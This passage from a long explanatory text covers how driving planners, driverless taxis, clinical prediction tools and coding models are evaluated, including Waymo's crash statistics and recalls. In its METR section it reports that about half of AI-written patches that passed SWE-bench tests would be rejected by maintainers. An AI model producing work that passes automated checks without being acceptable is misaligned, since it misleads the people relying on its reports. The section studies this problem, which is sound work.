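| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (both) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

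The Intelligent Driver Model is more than twenty years old. It follows the middle of the lane and sets its acceleration with one formula:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,(1 - T_{\text{speed}} - T_{\text{gap}}), \qquad T_{\text{speed}} = (v/v_0)^{\delta}, \qquad T_{\text{gap}} = (s^*/s)^{2}.$$

The car accelerates at up to $a$, but less as its speed $v$ approaches the target speed $v_0$ or as the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead shrinks towards the safety margin $s^*$. The exponent $\delta$ sets how abruptly it stops accelerating. This rule matches the human's path worse than any other planner in the table, often because it picks a different lane or speed, but it drives better than all four learned planners.

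The closed-loop scores have limits too. PDM-Closed simulates 15 possible plans and picks one with a scoring rule much like the benchmark's own. With reacting traffic, it scores 12 points more than the human's path, which is poor evidence that it drives better than a person. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) points out that the reacting traffic drives by a rule similar to the planner's, which may favour PDM-Closed. But PDM-Closed also beats the learned planners when the traffic is replayed, so this similarity can't be the whole explanation for its lead over them.

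PDM-Hybrid does well in both tests because it uses PDM-Closed's plan for the first two seconds and a learned correction after that. The correction doubles the score for matching the human driver, but it doesn't change how the simulated car drives, because the car's controller uses only the first two seconds of the plan.

### NAVSIM and its successor

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a compromise between the two kinds of test. The system sees real sensor data from one moment and plans the next four seconds. A simulated car then follows the plan while the other traffic repeats its recorded movements. The test set has about 12,000 such moments, and its makers filtered out long stretches of standing still or driving at constant speed. *SimWAM* (2026) gives the score as

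$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays in the drivable area. The fraction combines progress (EP), keeping enough time to avoid a collision (TTC) and comfort (C). A plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero, while one that makes no progress but is otherwise faultless scores 58 out of 100. For comparison, *iPad* (2025) lists a score of 89.1 for PDM-Closed when it is given the true positions of all objects.

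In NAVSIM, the system plans only once per case. *BLUE* (2026) notes that the benchmark therefore doesn't capture errors that build up or longer interactions with other drivers. Aich and colleagues found that NAVSIM's score was a weaker predictor of driving performance in CARLA, where the traffic reacts, than it had been on nuPlan.

The second version adds a stage to address this. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how researchers use real recordings to render, in advance, what the cameras would see from other positions the car might reach. The system plans again from each of these positions, and those closest to where its first plan ended count most. With $w_j$ as these weights, the final score is

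$$\text{first-stage score} \times \sum_j w_j \times \text{second-stage score}_j.$$

The score for each stage also covers traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. A system isn't penalized for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke, for instance by crossing a line to pass an obstacle. The hard test set has 450 real and 5,462 synthetic frames, according to *Mimir* (2025). *SV-WAM* (2026) reports that every method scores much lower on this set than on the ordinary one and attributes the drop to the second stage. Multiplying the two stage scores also lowers the result, since a system with 90% in both gets 81%. Across 83 planners, the scores correlated strongly with closed-loop results, but those results also came from a simulator.

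### CARLA and Bench2Drive

In CARLA, the simulator draws new camera images as the car moves, so errors can build up over a whole drive. Its driving score is the average over $N$ routes of the percentage completed, $R_i$, times a penalty factor $P_i$ that falls with each collision or traffic violation:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i P_i.$$

A car that stops halfway through a route without breaking any rule scores 50, and so does one that finishes the route with a penalty factor of 0.5. The score should therefore appear next to the share of routes completed and the number of collisions.

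Bench2Drive tests driving systems in CARLA on 220 routes of about 150 metres, with five routes for each of 44 situations such as merging or emergency braking. The routes on CARLA's own leaderboard are 7 to 10 km long, according to *AdaWM* (2025). Short routes show which situations a system can handle, but a high success rate on them doesn't mean it can complete a long drive. A system that handles each situation 95% of the time would get through 20 independent situations only 36% of the time.

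*VECTOR-Drive* (2026) lists an older system, TCP, with a driving score of 40.7 and a success rate of 15%. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a driving score of 77.9 and a success rate of 55% for its own system, the best in its comparison, though not necessarily the best on record. That system failed on 99 of the 220 short routes. With so few routes, its success rate has a margin of error of at least 6.6 points.

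A driving score can also depend on the controller's settings, just as a language model's score can depend on its scaffold. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested one trained model with different rules for choosing among the speeds it rated as safe. The success rate was 49.1% when the rule was to choose the middle speed and 40.5% when it was to choose the highest.

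### Waymo's rare situations

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has released recordings for a test of unusual situations. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes 4,021 segments, about 12 hours, showing the kinds of event that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. The test set for Waymo's 2025 challenge has 1,505 of these segments. Raters judged possible paths for each situation, and a plan scores well if it is close to a path they preferred. Although this is still a recorded-path test, it allows for more than one good answer, so a system can pass an obstacle on a different side from the recorded driver.

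### From the simulator to the road

There is little evidence on how well simulator scores predict driving in a full-size car. Codevilla and colleagues expected steering error to be only weakly linked to driving performance on real roads too, but were unsure about the details. Crash rates on public roads measure safety directly, but measuring them takes a great many miles of driving.

Some differences between simulator and road are easy to measure. *nuCarla* (2025) trained four types of detector on CARLA images labeled in the style of nuScenes. All of them scored above 0.7 in both average precision and the nuScenes Detection Score, substantially higher than the same types score on the real nuScenes recordings, partly because the simulated data leave out rare, difficult classes such as trailers. Aich and colleagues note that CARLA also does not simulate potholes or brick roads.

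Aich and colleagues also drove small robot vehicles, including a converted radio-controlled car on an uneven outdoor route with pedestrians. Weighting errors by the network's uncertainty predicted the driving score best in simulation, but the plain average error predicted it better on the outdoor route. They leave tests with full-size cars to future work.

### What recordings are still good for

Testing on recordings is much faster than testing in a simulator. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to score a detector on recorded data and three days to test it by driving in CARLA. Average precision tracked collisions closely in their experiment, so a developer with 50 candidate detectors could reasonably use recordings to discard the worst and test only the rest in the simulator. Recordings also contain real camera images and real human behaviour, which simulators imitate imperfectly.

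The value of recorded-path tests for planners depends heavily on the choice of cases. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends these tests, arguing that the problem with nuScenes is its test data and measures. *DriveE2E* (2025) gives this some support. On its more varied recordings, the planner that strayed farthest from the human's path also drove worst in simulation. This is weak evidence because it covers only five planners, and *DriveE2E* still considers closed-loop tests essential.

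An evaluator can also alter a recording to find out what a planner relies on. Li and colleagues replaced all of the camera images given to the planner VAD with blank ones. Its detector stopped working, but its planned paths hardly got worse. When they instead changed the car's speed input to 100 metres per second, its plans became wildly unrealistic. This showed, without a road test, that the planner made little use of its camera images.

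## Counting the miles needed to show that a driverless car is safe

Road crashes in the United States kill about one person for every 100 million miles of driving. A car with ten times that death rate would have a 90% chance of completing a million test miles without killing anyone. A million miles without a death is therefore very weak evidence that a car is safe.

### The rule of three

Suppose deaths occur independently of each other, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence can rule out any rate that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate left is the one for which

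$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works for any rare event. For example, a spam filter that blocks none of 300 good messages could still have a false positive rate of 1%.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. The US death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. If one person died along the way, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles in total. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that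 the fleet's injury rate is no higher.

Showing that the cars are better than people takes far more driving when the difference is small. If $\lambda_0$ is the human rate and $\lambda_1$ the cars' true rate, the number of miles needed is roughly

$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2.$$

In the formula, 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For cars with a death rate 20% below the human one, the formula gives 11.3 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars more than 500 years. With 5 billion miles, the chance of detecting the improvement would be only 50%. A larger improvement takes far fewer miles to prove, and 580 million would probably be enough if the cars' true death rate were 80% below the human one.

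Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish a car's safety before release by test-driving alone. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post by a safety researcher on the System Safety mailing list, objects that their calculation takes only a car's mileage into account. Nobody puts a car on the road without taking many precautions first, so the researcher and colleagues ask how much test-driving adds to the confidence people already had.

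The answer depends heavily on how confident the evaluator already was. Suppose a car is either as deadly as human drivers or ten times safer. An evaluator who starts out 50% sure that it is the safer kind should be 73% sure after 100 million miles without a death. An evaluator who starts out 95% sure should end up 98% sure, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier evidence.

### What Waymo's miles can settle

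Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, and counts every crash no matter who caused it. The intervals in the last column follow from Waymo's crash counts if we treat the human rates as exactly known.

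| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. Peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers found similar differences over fewer miles. Over 7.1 million miles, the rate of injury crashes was 80% below the human rate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

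Insurance claims provide a partial check, because they don't depend on crash reports. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), property damage claims were 88% less frequent than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims 92% less frequent.

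The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. Waymo takes the severity from police reports, and lists a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to 90%, so the finding that Waymo has far fewer of these crashes is more certain than the exact percentage.

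The rule of three helps interpret Waymo's figures for single cities. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either. In Los Angeles it drove 67.1 million miles, which puts the upper bound on its rate of these crashes at 0.045 per million miles, below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it drove 8.6 million miles, so the upper bound is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, and the clean record could be luck.

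It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo's total is now close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there have been no deaths, and Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately from serious injuries. The company says it hasn't driven enough to compare death rates. At its 2026 pace of over 4 million miles a week, it would take about 50 years to drive the 11.3 billion miles needed to show a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers. Waymo also points to a study in which it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are a reason to expect fewer deaths, but the study simulated the other road users.

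### What other operators' reports can show

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, requires every operator of driverless cars to report its crashes. The reports don't give a crash rate unless the operator also publishes its mileage. As *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, Waymo and Cruise reported more crashes than other operators because they had more cars on the road.

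*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types because mileage data is missing. It covers every operator that files reports, but it can't show whether any of them crashes more or less often than human drivers do.

According to Waymo's own figures, its cars have 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes per mile than human drivers. These crashes still make up about 48% of its injury crashes, compared with 17% for human drivers, because other types of crash have fallen even more. A reader with only the crash reports might wrongly conclude that Waymo's cars are unusually bad at avoiding front-to-rear collisions.

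### Choosing the human baseline

People don't report every crash to the police, but Waymo has to report even minor contact. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. The national estimate may be wrong for these particular cities, but even without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates of airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

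The human crash rate also depends on whether you count crashes or crashed vehicles. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the second rate is the right comparison. Using the first would make human drivers look almost twice as safe.

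Location makes an even bigger difference to crash rates. On the kinds of street where Waymo drives, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore uses local data, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

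Another objection is that Waymo's cars often drive empty between trips, when there is nobody inside to get hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries. This is a good answer for the overall result, though some of the reduction in injuries may still come from empty cars.

The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock cite a figure of 41% for the share of fatal crashes involving alcohol. Waymo says that it compares itself with all drivers to measure its effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. As a rough calculation, if leaving out impaired and distracted drivers halved the human rate of serious-injury crashes, Waymo's reduction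 would still be about 90%. Newer cars don't explain the gap either. In the insurance study, Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models.

Waymo uses an attentive driver as its standard for individual crashes. On January 23, 2026, one of its taxis hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Thubron, in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*, reports that Waymo said the car braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour, and that in the company's model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour.

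That comparison starts when the child appears, so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly. NHTSA (2026) notes that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars were nearby.

Waymo doesn't publish who was to blame for its crashes, which it calls a legal question. This matters little in a large sample, because the human baseline also includes drivers who did nothing wrong. But deaths are few enough that a single case can change the result. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who was thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to police statements in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A comparison that counts all deaths in crashes involving a Waymo would include his, but if it counts only deaths the software could have prevented, someone has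 to investigate the case first.

### A fault too rare to show up in the average

A similar collision ended the San Francisco driverless service of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

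In its recall filing that November, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver, so their crash rate could hardly have revealed the fault beforehand. A crash rate also couldn't have shown what went wrong, because it would count one injury crash whether the car stayed still or dragged the woman along.

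Crash counts also rely on honest reports. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA about a 2023 crash did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

### Miles driven with older software

Waymo combines the miles driven by every version of its software. It argues that separating them by version would leave too few crashes to compare, and that researchers routinely pool different versions of automatic emergency braking. It judges new software with separate safety checks before each release.

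Pooling miles from different software versions works for measuring the effect of the whole service so far, but it can hide a bad update. Suppose cars drive 240 million miles with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and an update then doubles that rate for the next 32 million miles. The pooled rate rises only to 0.75.

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how an update can introduce a fault. US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, the company's cars had long included a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and those cars drove on.

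Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, as NHTSA noted when it opened an investigation that October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The faulty behaviour didn't show up in those miles because it appeared only with the new software release, which was in wide use from mid-September. It didn't show up in the crash rate afterwards either, because none of these incidents led to a collision. Waymo installed newer software between November 5 and 17, and in December it recalled 3,067 vehicles.

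The violations continued. In CBS News's *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, the Austin school district says that one of its 20 citations came after Waymo had announced the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes one case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past.

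Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers are a poor standard here too. But this time a person working for Waymo made the mistake, so correcting the software's judgment about blocked buses would not have prevented it. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the 2025 fix had failed. Most of the violations the agency cited came after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

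An evaluator could count only the miles driven with the current software, but that leaves much less evidence. The faulty release was in wide use for about eight weeks, which at 4 million miles a week would give 32 million miles. Even with no deaths in those miles, by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 9.4 deaths per 100 million miles, almost nine times the human rate in RAND's calculation. Earlier miles are still useful if most of the software stays the same, but the developer needs other evidence that the update hasn't changed anything important.

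### New roads and weather

Conditions also change when a service expands. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio drove into a flooded road and was swept into a creek. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in the city 16 days earlier. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Waymo restricted driving in bad weather while it worked on a permanent fix.

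San Antonio isn't one of the five areas in Waymo's crash comparison. Tens of millions of miles in Phoenix and Los Angeles, where it seldom rains heavily, are weak evidence of how the cars will handle a flood in Texas.

Waymo also had problems on freeways, even in cities where it already had long records on ordinary streets. In June 2026, it recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) counts 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco.

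Waymo had stopped using freeways in May while it worked on the problem, but the problem returned. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and issued another recall over closed lanes, The Straits Times reports. The company said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Its published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so the 82% reduction in injury crashes is not evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers on freeways.

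## Deciding whether a system is ready for use

A hospital that buys an AI system can't assume it will work as well there as it did elsewhere. Before relying on the system, the hospital can run it alongside the existing process without acting on its output, then try it in a few wards. It can measure what happens to patients, compare results across groups of patients, and keep monitoring the system afterwards. It should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the system.

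### A sepsis predictor at a new hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which makes software for managing patient records, released a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. In its own documents, Epic reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83 (0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

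In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the sepsis prediction program on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the program raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. About one alert in eight was correct. In 7% of the patients with sepsis, the program caught a case that a clinician had missed.

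The two scores are based on different definitions of sepsis. Epic used billing codes, and the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone are imprecise and don't capture what matters to patients (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The program also took antibiotics into account, so its estimate could rise after a doctor had already started treatment. Results elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

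### Running the system silently

In a silent run, the system receives live data, but staff don't see its answers. The hospital learns how many alarms its staff would get and which threshold suits its patients.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran in the background, and the new one did better at every site. The table shows how much its results still varied.

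| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis patients left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss more than the intended 40% of cases. MetroHealth has the best area under the curve, but flags there are less likely to be correct than flags in Oregon because sepsis is rarer among MetroHealth's patients.

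The last row matters because the program is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. If we count them as missed, the threshold that catches 60% of cases at Michigan catches only about 42%. Many of these patients were probably already very ill when they arrived, so an alert might not have helped them much.

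A silent run also keeps alerts from influencing the labels. In this study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both orders. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which is some reassurance. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

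### A limited trial in Thai clinics

A silent run can't show what people do with the answers. Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, had matched specialists on stored photographs. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed its use and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. The nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures to an ophthalmologist. Some nurses were better than others at judging the pictures themselves.

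In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no properly darkened room, and slow internet connections held up the queue. A patient whose photograph was rejected might have to travel to a specialist, even if a nurse could see nothing wrong in it. A system that rejected 21% of photographs and was right about 95% of the rest would give a correct answer for only 75% of all photographs, and a test on stored photographs of good quality can't reveal this.

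The system did better in a later trial, which Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues describe in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022). It was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients. Specialists checked every image as a precaution. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, including those with ungradable photographs or poor eyesight. The trial shows that the system could work in real clinics, but it did not measure whether fewer people lost their sight.

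### Measuring outcomes instead of answers

A correct warning helps a patient only if somebody acts on it in time and the treatment works. The 2026 sepsis study was not designed to measure deaths, so it can't show whether the better predictions saved lives.

Breast screening offers stronger evidence. In a Swedish trial called MASAI, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with software. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the software group, the software estimated each woman's risk and marked suspicious spots, and only the highest-risk mammograms went to two radiologists. In results from 2025, the software group had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and required 44% fewer readings.

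Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, since some would never have caused illness. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of cancers found between screenings, after a mammogram that seemed clear. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. This difference could be due to chance, but the researchers aimed to show that the software group would do no worse, and they did. The software's good test performance held up when it was used with patients, although the trial hasn't shown a difference in deaths.

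### Patches that pass the tests

For software, one useful outcome is whether a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, would accept a change. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing who or what had written them.

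Maintainers don't always agree, so METR gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't fix the problem.

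The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because they had one attempt, while human programmers can revise their work after a review. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the benchmark's tests can also reject valid solutions, because programmers wrote the tests for one particular change. METR found this in only one of 27 tasks. With so few tasks, the true share could be as high as 19%, so METR's result doesn't conflict with OpenAI's earlier audit.

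A patch that needs more work can still save time. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier comparison, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of attempts at 18 tasks. METR's staff reviewed 15 patches and found that none was usable as it stood. They estimated that the four that had passed the tests would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, while the tasks had taken people an average of 1.3 hours. These are rough estimates from very few patches. They support having a programmer review the model's work rather than accepting every patch that passes the tests.

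### Results for each group

The 2026 sepsis study compared the program's accuracy across patients grouped by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy closely followed how common sepsis was in each group. The kind of hospital seemed to matter more. The program did worse at the specialist centres, where more patients developed sepsis late in their stay.

Some groups were small. Michigan had only 32 Asian patients with sepsis, so an estimate that the program catches 60% of their cases would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. A limited trial may be too short to detect even a serious problem in a small group, so the comparison has to continue after the system is in general use.

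### Monitoring and withdrawal

Monitoring can reveal problems that didn't exist during the trial, such as a faulty software update or a change in the patients. The owner can find them sooner by counting warning signs as well as accidents. European Commission researchers tested two such signs on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that collects documents on vehicle regulation. The area under the curve for distinguishing crashes from normal driving was 0.883 for the distance to the vehicle ahead and 0.832 for the time left before a collision. Near misses are common enough to give an early warning, though these results don't prove that either sign would predict a driverless car's crashes.

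Before launch, the owner should write down what would lead them to withdraw the system and name someone with the authority to switch it off. Otherwise a poor system can stay in use for years. More than 100 health care organisations still used Epic's original sepsis program in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have had good local results, but Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

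### Making a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a driverless shuttle, the main claim might be "This shuttle is safe enough to carry passengers on this route, in daylight, at up to 15 miles an hour." It depends on smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

- The shuttle detects people early enough to stop. Evidence includes detection scores at different distances and braking tests on a track.
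- It stops safely when a sensor fails. Engineers can disconnect each sensor in turn and record what happens.
- Someone can help when it gets stuck. The operator can time how long staff take to respond and check whether their instructions are right.
- A software update won't undo any of this. The operator repeats the important tests before each release.

A benchmark score supports only part of the first claim. As with Kane's bridge, one failed claim can bring down the whole case.

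People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may look only for evidence in its favour. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. A safety case therefore needs independent reviewers who try to prove it wrong.

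### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose throughout their lifetime. It sets no minimum score, but in the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. They must also guard against attacks such as adversarial examples. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Spam filters aren't on the high-risk list, and road vehicles mainly follow their own approval rules.

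A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules on fully automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists requirements including an audited safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring after release. The software must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. The rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

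UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month later. But a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object to the main regulation, No. 185. It can't take effect before the end of January 2027, and it will fail if more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that even if the regulation takes effect, it won't by itself allow driverless vehicles onto public roads. In the United States, NHTSA is still updating its voluntary guidance and accepting comments until July 31, 2027.

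NIST's guidance on benchmarks is voluntary too. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented a first draft for language models, AI 800-2, and asked for comments by March 31, 2026. The draft recommends that evaluators define their objective before choosing a benchmark. Researchers at Princeton University replied that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and they want the final version to cover reliability. A companion document, AI 800-3, offers statistical methods for measuring the uncertainty in scores, which NIST demonstrates on 22 language models.

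### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a spam filter and the software for a driverless shuttle each make the wrong choice in 10 of 10,000 recorded cases. For the filter, a wrong choice means blocking a good message.

A spam filter that wrongly blocks one in 1,000 good messages would block about one a day at a company that receives 1,000 of them. If the filter moves suspicious mail to a folder, the recipient can usually recover it. A self-driving shuttle with the same error rate might face 100 situations a day in which a wrong choice could hurt someone, so it would make one wrong choice every ten days. If one in 100 of those wrong choices injures somebody and the shuttle covers 100 miles a day, it would cause 10 injuries per million miles. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles.

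| | Spam filter | Driverless shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Two weeks beside the old filter | Software plans while a person drives |
| Limited trial | One department, with mail moved to a folder | One route at low speed, with a safety driver |
| Outcome | Lost orders and time spent on spam | Injuries, near misses and passengers' falls |
| Groups | Senders writing in other languages | Children, wheelchair users, people out after dark |
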